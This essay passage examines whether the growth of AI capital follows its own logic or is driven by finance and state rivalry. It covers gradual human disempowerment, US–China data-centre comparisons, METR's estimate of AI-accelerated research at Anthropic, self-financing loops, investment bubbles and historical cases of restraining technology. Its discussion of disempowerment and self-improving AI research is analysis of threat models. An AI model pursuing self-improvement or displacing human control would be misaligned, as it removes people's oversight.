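Competition could also take control away from the people who now compete. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Consumers do around 70% of the spending in the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

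If AI becomes better and cheaper at nearly all of this work, a company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than one that doesn't, and a government that keeps human planners will worry about a rival that has replaced them. People would lose their influence through many decisions that each look sensible, without anyone planning a takeover or any machine rebelling. As they lost influence in the economy, they would also be less able to defend themselves in politics. Kulveit and his colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

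Expectations also make automation more likely. If firms and students think AI will soon do a job, they invest less in learning it and more in AI. In an extreme case, Kulveit and colleagues imagine a booming economy that mostly builds computing infrastructure for purposes that people neither chose nor understand. That would be close to autonomous technology in Ellul's sense, although people would have reached it through ordinary business and politics.

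The paper draws on both camps. It cites Dafoe's theory and a 2021 paper by D. Leggett that describes corporations as "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose". It also quotes a 2024 article by MacInnes and others, who write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

Keeping people in charge is like spending 100 in the spending game. Kulveit and his colleagues consider laws that require human oversight, and taxes on AI revenue that would pay for human work. They warn that the more such rules cost, the more reason companies have to get round them. A country that adopts them alone may also find that the strongest economies are those where people have lost the most influence. They therefore expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, and think success will depend on international coordination.

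The argument relies on AI being better than people at almost everything, including jobs where customers or voters may want a person. The comparison with oil states also gives some reason for hope. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, largely because it already had strong democratic institutions when the oil was found in 1969. That suggests that institutions set up before the money arrives can matter a great deal.

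In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios are technologically deterministic. In them, each loss of influence leads to more losses, and nobody seriously resists. He expects people to organise against AI long before it could displace them, and thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives.

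Jedlička is right that a forecast should include opponents who act while they still have power, as the residents now fighting data centres do. But Kulveit and his colleagues discuss strikes, protests and revolutions, mainly to explain why AI might weaken them, and they say that people can still intervene. Jedlička also borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. The metaphor fits a single decision-maker better than rivals who each fear that another will go first. Unless resistance spreads, opposition in one country might only change who goes ahead with the technology.

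### The United States and China

The two countries building the most AI capital are rivals with very different political systems, so comparing them may be informative. Companies in both countries use much the same methods. Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, sells "hypernode" servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the American research group Epoch AI, estimates that Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to identify the cooling units on and around the buildings, and from these estimated how much power the servers inside could use.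 They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably there.

The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Even if Horinger is at the top of that range, Colossus 2 would be about eight times as large. Horinger is also one of the biggest sites in China. Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it.

Horinger is not catching up with the largest AI data centres either. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first clearing of land to October 2023 and projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about 1.7 times its present size. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold over the eighteen months to early 2028.

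The gap between China and the United States is narrower than the gap between these two sites, at least in buildings and power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes electricity as China's strength because the country is building power plants quickly.

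China's weakness is chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the main chip at Horinger, does about three-quarters of the work of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 does about two and a half times as much as an H100. Memory is an even tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, though it expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028. Much of this gap results from American export controls, so a large part of the difference in scale comes from a political decision rather than from the nature of the technology or a Chinese preference for smaller data centres.

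Chinese companies get around part of the problem by renting computers abroad. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of a South China Morning Post story, estimates this foreign capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, or about twelve Horingers, and gives a forecast of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027. The companies evidently want far more computing than they can build at home.

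Ownership differs too, but less than the political systems do. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that about 75% of the computing power it tracked is in the United States and 15% in China, and that private companies have outpaced governments as owners. Neither Huawei nor ByteDance is listed on a stock exchange. Huawei has no outside shareholders and says its employees own it. According to Everlyn and colleagues, several of the largest owners of Chinese data centres have never been listed. This counts against the idea that stock-market pressure is essential to the buildup, but not against capitalism in general, since these companies still compete for customers and profit.

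The Chinese state has more say over where companies build data centres. In 2022 it chose Horinger as part of its "Eastern Data, Western Compute" programme, which directs data centres to inland regions with more land and cheaper power. The government says it aims to get AI into ordinary industries, a more modest goal than that of the American companies trying to build general AI. Chinese developers often publish their models for anyone to download, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs. Publishing may suit a company that is short of chips, because others then run the model on their own machines.

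### Two cases or one?

The fact that communist China and capitalist America both build giant data centres does not prove that the technology is responsible, because one country may be copying the other. Francis Galton raised the classic version of this objection in 1889, after the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs in some 350 societies. Galton asked how many of them had borrowed their customs from one another, since ten societies that copied the same neighbour are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

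Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose every advanced country is certain to build if technology determines the outcome, and each has a 30% chance of building if it doesn't. In the second case, the chance that two independent countries both build is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so seeing both build would favour determinism by about 11 to 1. But if the second country has a 90% chance of copying the first, the chance that both build is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%, and the odds fall to 3.7 to 1. Seeing just one country build would give odds of 3.3 to 1, so the second adds almost no evidence.

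China and the United States are clearly not independent of each other. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is full of bugs. China's move towards its own chips is also partly a reaction to America. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips beginning to power training runs after export controls made Nvidia's best processors hard to buy. China also influences the United States, since American companies cite Chinese progress when they ask Washington for help.

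The similarities between the two countries therefore do little to settle the question. A developer with the same methods but no contest to win would be a more useful case. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model built with public money and free for anyone to use. They trained it on about 4,000 of the 10,000 or so Nvidia processors in a national supercomputer that also serves other sciences. They used much the same kind of neural network and the same make of chip as the American companies, but stopped at about a twentieth of the size of Horinger. Apertus is less capable than the leading commercial models, but this did not ruin anyone in Switzerland financially. Switzerland could have afforded to spend a good deal more, so lack of money is unlikely to explain why the project stopped there.

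## Can the buildup pay for and extend itself?

Apertus stayed small because the people in charge of it stopped adding computers. If AI grew by its own logic, it would depend less and less on decisions like theirs, because each round of AI would supply what the next one needed. This could happen through a technical loop, in which AI helps researchers build better AI, or a financial loop, in which income from AI pays for the next round of chips, data centres and training.

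### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on the technical loop comes from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's test results, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

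The published part of the evidence is an index that combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

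METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check the guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers.

On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. The group derived this from METR's figures, so it is not an independent measurement. (Eighty per cent of a doubling, in multiplicative terms, is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) The group now thinks that AI will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. Extending the recent trend in a straight line puts this in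 July or September, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the model's settings. Their own simulation gave a median of February when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November. So large an error makes the model a shaky guide to next year, although it underestimated the speed-up rather than overestimating it.

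Doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's abilities depend on its developers' methods and the amount of computing used to train it. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments, which also need computing power. If work and experiments matter equally, a threefold gain in methods takes a ninefold gain in work, because √9 = 3. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates that doubling overall progress takes about a tenfold gain in researchers' work, though this figure is very uncertain.

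Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve, which looks like a good match. But METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools are much better now, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

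In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the figures in it. Anthropic's safety policy treats a factor of two as a warning threshold.

### What the technical loop still has to buy

Some of the speed-up that METR credits to AI may come from extra computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

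L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research work by people or AI, and C is the computing power for experiments. If C stays the same, L has to grow about 3.5-fold to double the pace. If the company also doubles C, L only has to double. Tadepalli argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong reason to buy more computers for them, and that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once one counts these. The exact share depends on how much Anthropic bought. METR ruled out a different explanation, which was faster growth in the computing used for training.

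Somebody has to pay for those computers, so the technical loop depends partly on the financial one. AI does save some computing. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for writing and testing programs, had recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity and cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. But adding computers still requires advanced chips, most of which come from factories in Taiwan and South Korea, with machines that take years to order and install. Utilities also have to build power lines, and directors have to approve the budgets.

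People at Anthropic are evidently trying to build a self-improving process, and they give competition as a reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as saying that its core plan is to "close the loop", and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

It is also unclear whether the process would keep going. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement r times as large. As a multiple of the first improvement, the total is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. With r at 0.5, the total is only twice the first improvement. With r at 1 or more, the total keeps growing until the researchers run short of something else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns, but a doubled pace over one year is compatible with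 r at 0.5 and with r at 1 or more.

### The self-financed share

The financial loop is easier to measure. The self-financed share is the cash that AI returns divided by the cost of the next round of building. If AI returns 40 and companies plan to spend 160, the share is a quarter, and outsiders must supply the other 120. Outsiders are anyone outside the AI business, including Google's search advertisers, whose money Google can spend on AI without borrowing.

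The share can rise while the need for outside money also rises. In this invented example, returns triple in each round and costs double.

| Round | Cost | Cash returned | Self-financed share | Needed from outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 160 | 40 | 25% | 120 |
| 2 | 320 | 120 | 38% | 200 |
| 3 | 640 | 360 | 56% | 280 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 1,080 | 84% | 200 |
| 5 | 2,560 | 3,240 | 127% | 0 |

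Outsiders have to put in a total of 800 before the loop closes, and they must put in the most in round 3, when it is already more than half closed. The share also shows how much of the building would continue without their money. Spending would drop from 160 to 40 in round 1, but by only about a sixth in round 4.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that the loss excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based pay and that an operating loss is not the same as cash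 spent. OpenAI lost about $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter.

Putting OpenAI's self-financed share at zero would be slightly unfair, because its costs include research and training for future models, which belong to the next round. Its costs for the quarter were about $20.9 billion. If, say, $6 billion of that went to serving existing customers, the remaining $4 billion of revenue would cover 27% of the other $14.9 billion.

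Anthropic's accounts look much healthier. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.3 billion, operating cash flow of $3.93 billion and capital spending of only $482 million, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. On those figures, its operations generated about eight times the cash needed to cover its capital spending.

But Anthropic spends so little on equipment because it mostly rents it from other companies. Tully counts $630 billion in computing contracts, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. (Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion.) In the second quarter Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing, and at that rate the $630 billion would last 28 years. The contracts make sense only if the company expects to grow enormously. Investors backed that expectation with $65 billion in May, and in November they bought shares at $83 each in a public offering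 that *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) calls the largest ever.

Anthropic rents computers from Amazon and Microsoft, so adding up all three companies' AI revenue counts some dollars twice. Some of the money also comes from the suppliers. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, which then rents Amazon's computers, and the rent looks like outside demand. For the buildup as a whole, only payments from AI's end users, both people and businesses, count as cash returned.

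### The companies that own the machines

The credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings studied Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX in August 2026, and Gibson (2026) summarises the results in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*. S&P expects all six to spend more cash than they take in during both 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029. They are filling the gap by borrowing, issuing shares and signing leases. Some use special purpose vehicles, which are separate companies that own a data centre and borrow against it. Some also give residual value guarantees, promising to pay lenders or landlords if the building is worth less than agreed. These arrangements make it harder to tell who would bear the losses.

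A Goldman Sachs team led by Ryan Hammond estimates that the five big American cloud companies will spend about $800 billion this year and will need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even, a level they have not yet reached. For strong returns all round, users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications, compared with about $1.5 trillion in worldwide spending on all software in 2026. The estimates come from a note to clients, which Bloomberg reported and الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026) carried in Arabic.

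Breaking even in Goldman's sense is much easier than funding the buildup from its own revenue. Goldman expects the five companies to spend $1.4 trillion in 2028. Even if they kept all of $300 billion in revenue, it would cover only about a fifth of that spending.

A rough figure for the present is lower still. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $27 billion in revenue in the third quarter, although 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) notes that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full while OpenAI counts only its own share. The five cloud companies spend $800 billion a year, or $200 billion in an average quarter, so the two developers' revenue would have covered about 14% of that spending even if serving their customers had cost nothing. This estimate leaves out revenue from the cloud companies' own AI products and includes some spending unrelated to AI.

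Revenue is still below spending on equipment, but it is growing faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for computing, which brings in more revenue. He found that the leading developers' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. In the third quarter, OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues each grew by 45–50%, a pace of four- to fivefold a year, while spending on equipment is roughly doubling each year. If both trends continued, revenue would catch up with spending in about two and a half years. But each would then be about $4 trillion a year, or around an eighth of today's American economy, so at least one of them will probably slow down well before that.

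Goldman forecasts that growth in spending will fall from about 100% this year to 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028, and S&P's models assume something similar. In these forecasts, the companies' cash flow recovers partly because they build less aggressively. That is a poor fit for autonomous technology, since a buildup that could pay for and extend itself should be able to speed up.

### When the same answer costs less

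The cost of getting a given result from AI falls as chips and software improve. Suppose, for illustration, that it falls 13-fold a year. If prices fall as fast, a company has to sell 13 times as many answers each year to keep its revenue level. Users would benefit, but anyone who has borrowed to build a data centre could find it harder to repay the debt. Sales may grow enough to make up for the lower prices. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) lists aggressive price cuts and better models among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery. Better software also benefits data centre owners directly by letting their existing chips do more work.

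Falling costs make it harder to argue that the technology itself requires a trillion dollars a year. At the rate assumed here, a society that was happy with this year's AI could have it next year for a thirteenth of the cost. Companies keep spending more because they want abilities that nobody has yet, or fear that a rival will get them first. But some of the savings depend on this spending, since developers often train small, cheap models on the answers of large, expensive ones.

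### Railways and fibre after the crash

Investors have abandoned new technologies before. British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had authorised. But construction peaked in 1847, two years after share prices, because people who had bought shares with a small deposit were legally obliged to pay the rest. Anthropic's non-cancellable contracts could similarly keep construction going for a while after investors lose interest.

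In the United States, Jay Cooke's bank failed in September 1873 while it was financing the Northern Pacific Railway. Construction stopped at Bismarck, in what is now North Dakota, and the line to the Pacific opened ten years later. After another crash in 1893, companies that owned about a quarter of American track went into receivership, under court control. Their trains kept running throughout, and the banker J. P. Morgan reorganised many of the companies and gained a large say in their management.

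The telecoms boom of the late 1990s relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing nearly 13-fold a year. Traffic was closer to doubling once a year. Companies laid so much optical fibre that after the crash only a few per cent of it was in use. WorldCom, one of the main sources of the claim, went bankrupt in 2002. A Singapore company bought most of Global Crossing, whose worldwide network had cost billions, for $250 million. Traffic kept growing, and the cheap fibre later carried online video.

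So when finance stopped, building slowed sharply and ownership changed hands, but the technology survived. An important difference with AI is that fibre can lie in the ground for ten years and still work just as well, while a server that lasts six years would be nearly worthless by the time demand caught up. The buildings and grid connections would keep much more of their value, and the trained models could still run wherever someone had enough chips.

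### Perez on bubbles

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the Venezuelan economist Carlota Perez offers a theory of why these crashes recur. She describes five great surges of technology since 1771, beginning with mechanised cotton mills and ending with computers. Each starts with an installation period of two or three decades, when investors hoping for high returns pour money into the new industries and build far more than customers yet need. After a crash, a deployment period begins. Industrial companies take the lead from financiers, governments make new rules, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy. Perez considers the bubble wasteful but useful, because it pays for railways or cables that cautious investors would never have financed.

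Perez's theory rests on only five cases, and she knew how most of them had turned out before she fitted the theory to them. She later had to treat the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as two parts of a single turning point. She has also argued that AI belongs to the computer revolution rather than starting a new one, so her theory gives no clear reason to expect an AI crash and no clear date for one.

Her account draws on both sides. New technologies arrive in clusters that no investor planned, which fits the evolutionary view. But investors decide how fast they are installed, and politics determines what they are used for. Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Roosevelt's America, for example, all used mass production for different ends.

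### The AI winters

AI has been through two long funding slumps, known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that the field had delivered little of what it had promised, and Britain soon stopped supporting AI research at all but a few universities. The American military also cut its funding. Funding returned in the early 1980s for programs that reasoned with explicit rules, then fell again at the end of the decade, when the market for Lisp computers collapsed.

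Neural network research survived with few resources. By the late 1990s, networks developed at Bell Labs were reading more than a tenth of the cheques written in the United States. In 2004 a Canadian research institute began giving modest grants to a group around Geoffrey Hinton, whose students won the image-recognition contest of 2012. A few professors with ordinary computers can keep an idea alive, which supports the evolutionary view that knowledge is very hard to stop.

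But the AI winters ended only when funding returned, and a similar halt would set AI back more now. Researchers in the 1990s could run their networks on one computer, but a professor's grant can't pay for training a leading model today. Without large investors, existing models would get cheaper and more widespread, while work on bigger ones would slow or stop. Ellul could still say that technique as a whole had moved on, but the halts favour political economy as the explanation for AI capital, which is what investors are paying for.

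### What would count as closing the loop

The technical loop would be closed if a company's research kept speeding up without more human staff or more computers for experiments. METR's study can't show this, because Anthropic was also growing. Even if the loop closed, AI would supply only better software. For AI to extend its own hardware, machines would have to make the chips and build the power stations with hardly any human labour, which is well beyond what robots can do today.

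The financial loop would close if payments from final users covered each new round of investment, and the replacement of worn-out chips, for several years in a row. Search profits, new loans and investments by suppliers wouldn't count. The recovery in cash flow that S&P forecasts for 2029 wouldn't be enough to show that the loop had closed, because the six companies' cash flow includes their earnings from advertising, shopping and rockets.

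The owners of a business that pays for itself can still decide what to do with the money. Google's search engine has financed itself for more than twenty years, and in 2024 its parent company spent more on buying back its own shares than on equipment. If AI companies could fund the buildup from their own revenue, their managers would no longer depend on lenders and would have more choice about whether to build. A company that kept building after its directors had decided to stop would be better evidence of autonomy. Meta built less after Zuckerberg cut its budget in response to a shareholder revolt in 2022.

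## What attempts to restrain or redirect technology show

Zuckerberg's cut slowed Meta's building for about a year, but Meta and other companies kept developing AI. People who try to restrain a technology often disagree about what counts as success. They can stop its use everywhere or only slow it down. They can move it somewhere else, which may be all that the neighbours of a planned data centre want. They can change its form, for instance by making data centres supply their own power, or change who owns it, as supporters of public data centres propose.

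What a person expects to be possible depends on what she thinks drives the technology.

| Result | If technology follows its own logic | If profit and finance drive it | If rivalry between states drives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping it | Almost impossible | Possible if owners and lenders stop paying | Possible only if all the rivals stop |
| Slowing it | Possible for a while | Possible by making it cost more or earn less | Possible by agreement, but risky alone |
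| Moving it | Likely after any local ban | Likely if another place is about as cheap | Possible, but governments will want to keep it at home |
| Changing its form | Possible in the details | Possible if another form pays better | Possible if it costs no military strength |
| Changing its owner | Possible, with little effect | Possible, with a large effect | Likely, as governments take more control |

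### The substitutes argument

Barnett and two fellow entrepreneurs argue that people can easily restrain a technology when something else does the job about as well for nearly the same price. People can also hold one back when its benefits would take decades to arrive. But the three expect somebody to develop any technology that gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage nothing else can provide. They use this rule to explain why Americans could nearly give up nuclear power while several countries built nuclear weapons, and they expect AI to be developed as the weapons were. They accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate such a technology, but not that anyone can forgo it.

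Drago again objects that the claim is unfalsifiable, because one can always decide afterwards that an abandoned technology was not decisive. He has a point, but looking at what people at the time expected to gain from the technology partly avoids the problem.

Nuclear power fits the argument fairly well. American utilities ordered about 250 reactors and cancelled about half of them, including every one they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Protesters made construction slower and more expensive, but utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. It was mainly utility directors and lenders who stopped the expansion, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than the utilities had expected, interest rates were high, and coal could supply the power instead.

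Austrians made a more deliberate choice. In November 1978, 50.5% of voters opposed starting up the country's first nuclear power station, which had already been built at Zwentendorf. It has never run, and utilities built a coal-fired station nearby. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy shut its last reactors in 1990. Italy now imports more than a tenth of its electricity, much of it from France and Switzerland, which have reactors, so some of the nuclear generation moved across the border.

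A substitute can also be much worse than the original. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, ending a two-decade phase-out. The economist Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the phase-out was costing €3–8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution from fossil-fuel power stations. The availability of substitutes also doesn't explain why countries chose differently. Italy and France both had little oil or coal of their own, yet France built enough reactors to supply about 70% of its electricity.

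Drago adds that people can create a substitute on purpose. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with coal, and governments subsidised it until it could. He calls this differential technological development, speeding up a safer technology so that it precedes or replaces a more harmful one. Renewables supplied about a third of the world's electricity in 2024, less than the close to half that Drago cites. The world also burned a record amount of coal that year, so renewables have slowed the growth of fossil fuel use but not yet ended it.

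Drago wants AI developers to build tools that keep workers competitive with fully automatic systems. He thinks they must do it soon, while ordinary people still earn enough to be important customers. If this worked, it would change what AI does more than how much of it companies build, because a tool that helps an accountant may use as much computing power as one that replaces her.

### Bombs, codes and spinning machines

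The argument about irreplaceable advantages is weaker for nuclear weapons, its main example. In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today. According to Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), governments started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and took them apart around 1990.

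Barnett and his co-authors could answer that many of these governments had a substitute, since Japan, West Germany and others relied on American protection. This is true of many but not of South Africa, and Sweden gave up a serious programme in the 1960s without joining an alliance. The United States and the Soviet Union had the power to press other countries into restraint, and they offered security guarantees and help with nuclear energy in return. The policy has also done terrible harm, as in 2003, when the American and British governments justified the invasion of Iraq mainly by weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. It did not work everywhere either, since India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested bombs after the main treaty came into force in 1970.

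The attempt to restrict encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, turned out very differently. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Software for foreign customers typically used 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion (2^40). In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, linked about 250 computers and found such a key in three and a half hours. A 128-bit key would have taken 2^88 times as many guesses. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials decode calls, but hardly anyone bought it.

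US officials could restrict American companies' encryption exports, but they couldn't stop the underlying mathematics from spreading. When Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP reached other countries, they investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters published the program as a printed book, which anyone could export and scan. American firms complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and in January 2000 the government gave up most of the controls. Weak export keys remained in web software, and researchers were still finding ways to exploit them in 2015.

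Encryption and nuclear weapons both offered a quick advantage that nothing else could match. Governments failed almost completely to hold back encryption but have limited nuclear weapons for eighty years. The main difference is how easily people can copy them. Encryption is information, whereas a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make these are expensive and hard to hide. Barnett and his co-authors can say that nobody has given up either technology entirely. But that claim applies equally to bombs held by nine countries and encryption on every mobile phone, so it leaves out most of what a government would want to know.

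A trained AI model is a file, and a company can't take it back after publishing it. Most AI capital is easier to control, as uranium enrichment plants are, because only a few factories make the best chips and a gigawatt data centre is visible from the air.

Britain's ban on exporting machinery shows a different problem, which is that one country's restrictions may not stop a technology from spreading. Parliament restricted the emigration of skilled workers from 1719 and the export of cotton machinery from 1774. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed for America having memorized the designs. By the end of 1790 he had machines spinning cotton in Rhode Island, about twenty years after Richard Arkwright built his first water-powered mill in Derbyshire. British machine makers complained that foreigners who could not buy their machines were learning to build them,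 and Parliament lifted the last restrictions in 1843.

Barnett and his co-authors cite Britain's attempt to keep cotton machinery to itself as a failure to control technology. Britain wanted to own all of the machinery, and for a while it owned most of it, but it was not trying to do without it. The case is therefore a good precedent for one country's attempt to keep a technology from another, but it offers little evidence about whether a society can restrain itself.

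Barnett and his co-authors find human cloning the hardest example. Scottish scientists created Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1996, and dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of people. Barnett and his co-authors answer that a cloned child would take decades to give a country any advantage. Polo is good evidence for this, because a cloned horse can give a player an advantage within a few years. In December 2016 the Argentine player Adolfo Cambiaso won his country's most important tournament riding six clones of the same mare.

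Still, the slowness of any national benefit can't fully explain the restraint on human cloning. Some rich people would presumably like a clone of themselves or of a dead child, whether or not it raised GDP. They face laws, doctors who would lose their licences, and a serious risk of harm to the child, since Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. Restraint required little sacrifice because no large industry depended on human cloning. It required even less after 2006, when the Japanese researcher Shinya Yamanaka provided another substitute by finding a way to make cells resembling embryonic stem cells without using embryos.

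### What people gave up

In a comment on his research, Maas says he has collected about 160 candidate cases of delayed or abandoned technologies, many of which he still has to check. The essay describes some of the more surprising ones. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material without an explosion.

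Quite a few of the cases look less like restraint when examined closely. In 1963 the American military put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but by the time it dropped the idea, ordinary communications satellites could do the job better. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the manly image of petrol engines, but drivers also had good reason to dislike batteries that ran down after a few dozen miles. The 250-year Japanese ban on firearms he describes was closer to a strict limit on making them, and the shoguns could maintain it because no rival seriously threatened them until the American warships arrived in 1853.

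Maas expects this kind of reply. He notes that when a government drops a powerful technology, people tend to conclude that it would never have worked. They also remember the dangerous weapons that arms control failed to prevent and overlook the ones that were never built. He finds a few cases in which leaders held back because of treaties, public pressure or real concern about the risks. These cases refute the claim that restraint never happens, but they do not show how often it happens, since nobody has a full list of the technologies that people might have restrained.

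He was not optimistic about restraining AI. In 2022 he wrote that restraint had been easier in the past when a project took a long time and had no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. The first two conditions are still missing, because AI companies sell each model while they work on the next and compete with other companies. The third has begun to appear. ZNetwork, a left-wing site, cites polls in which seven in ten Americans oppose the construction of data centres. But AI is widely used, so many of these opponents probably dislike the construction more than AI itself.

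The historian Alex Roland, with his metaphor of the open door, leaves more room for choice than either Maas or the Mechanize entrepreneurs. Jedlička reports that in *War and Technology* (2016), Roland argues that people decide twice, once when they invent something (opening the door) and again when they use it (going through). Those who want to use a technology may also hire others to invent it, as governments have often done with weapons.

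Austrians paid for a nuclear reactor at Zwentendorf and then voted narrowly not to turn it on, which shows that building a technology and using it are separate decisions. Refusing the plant was harder once it existed, because it meant writing off a great deal of money. AI companies typically both fund the development of a technology and sell it, so outsiders have little time to intervene between the decision to develop it and the decision to use it. They have more time to intervene over data centres, which need land, permits and a power supply before anyone can use them.

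### The neighbours' veto

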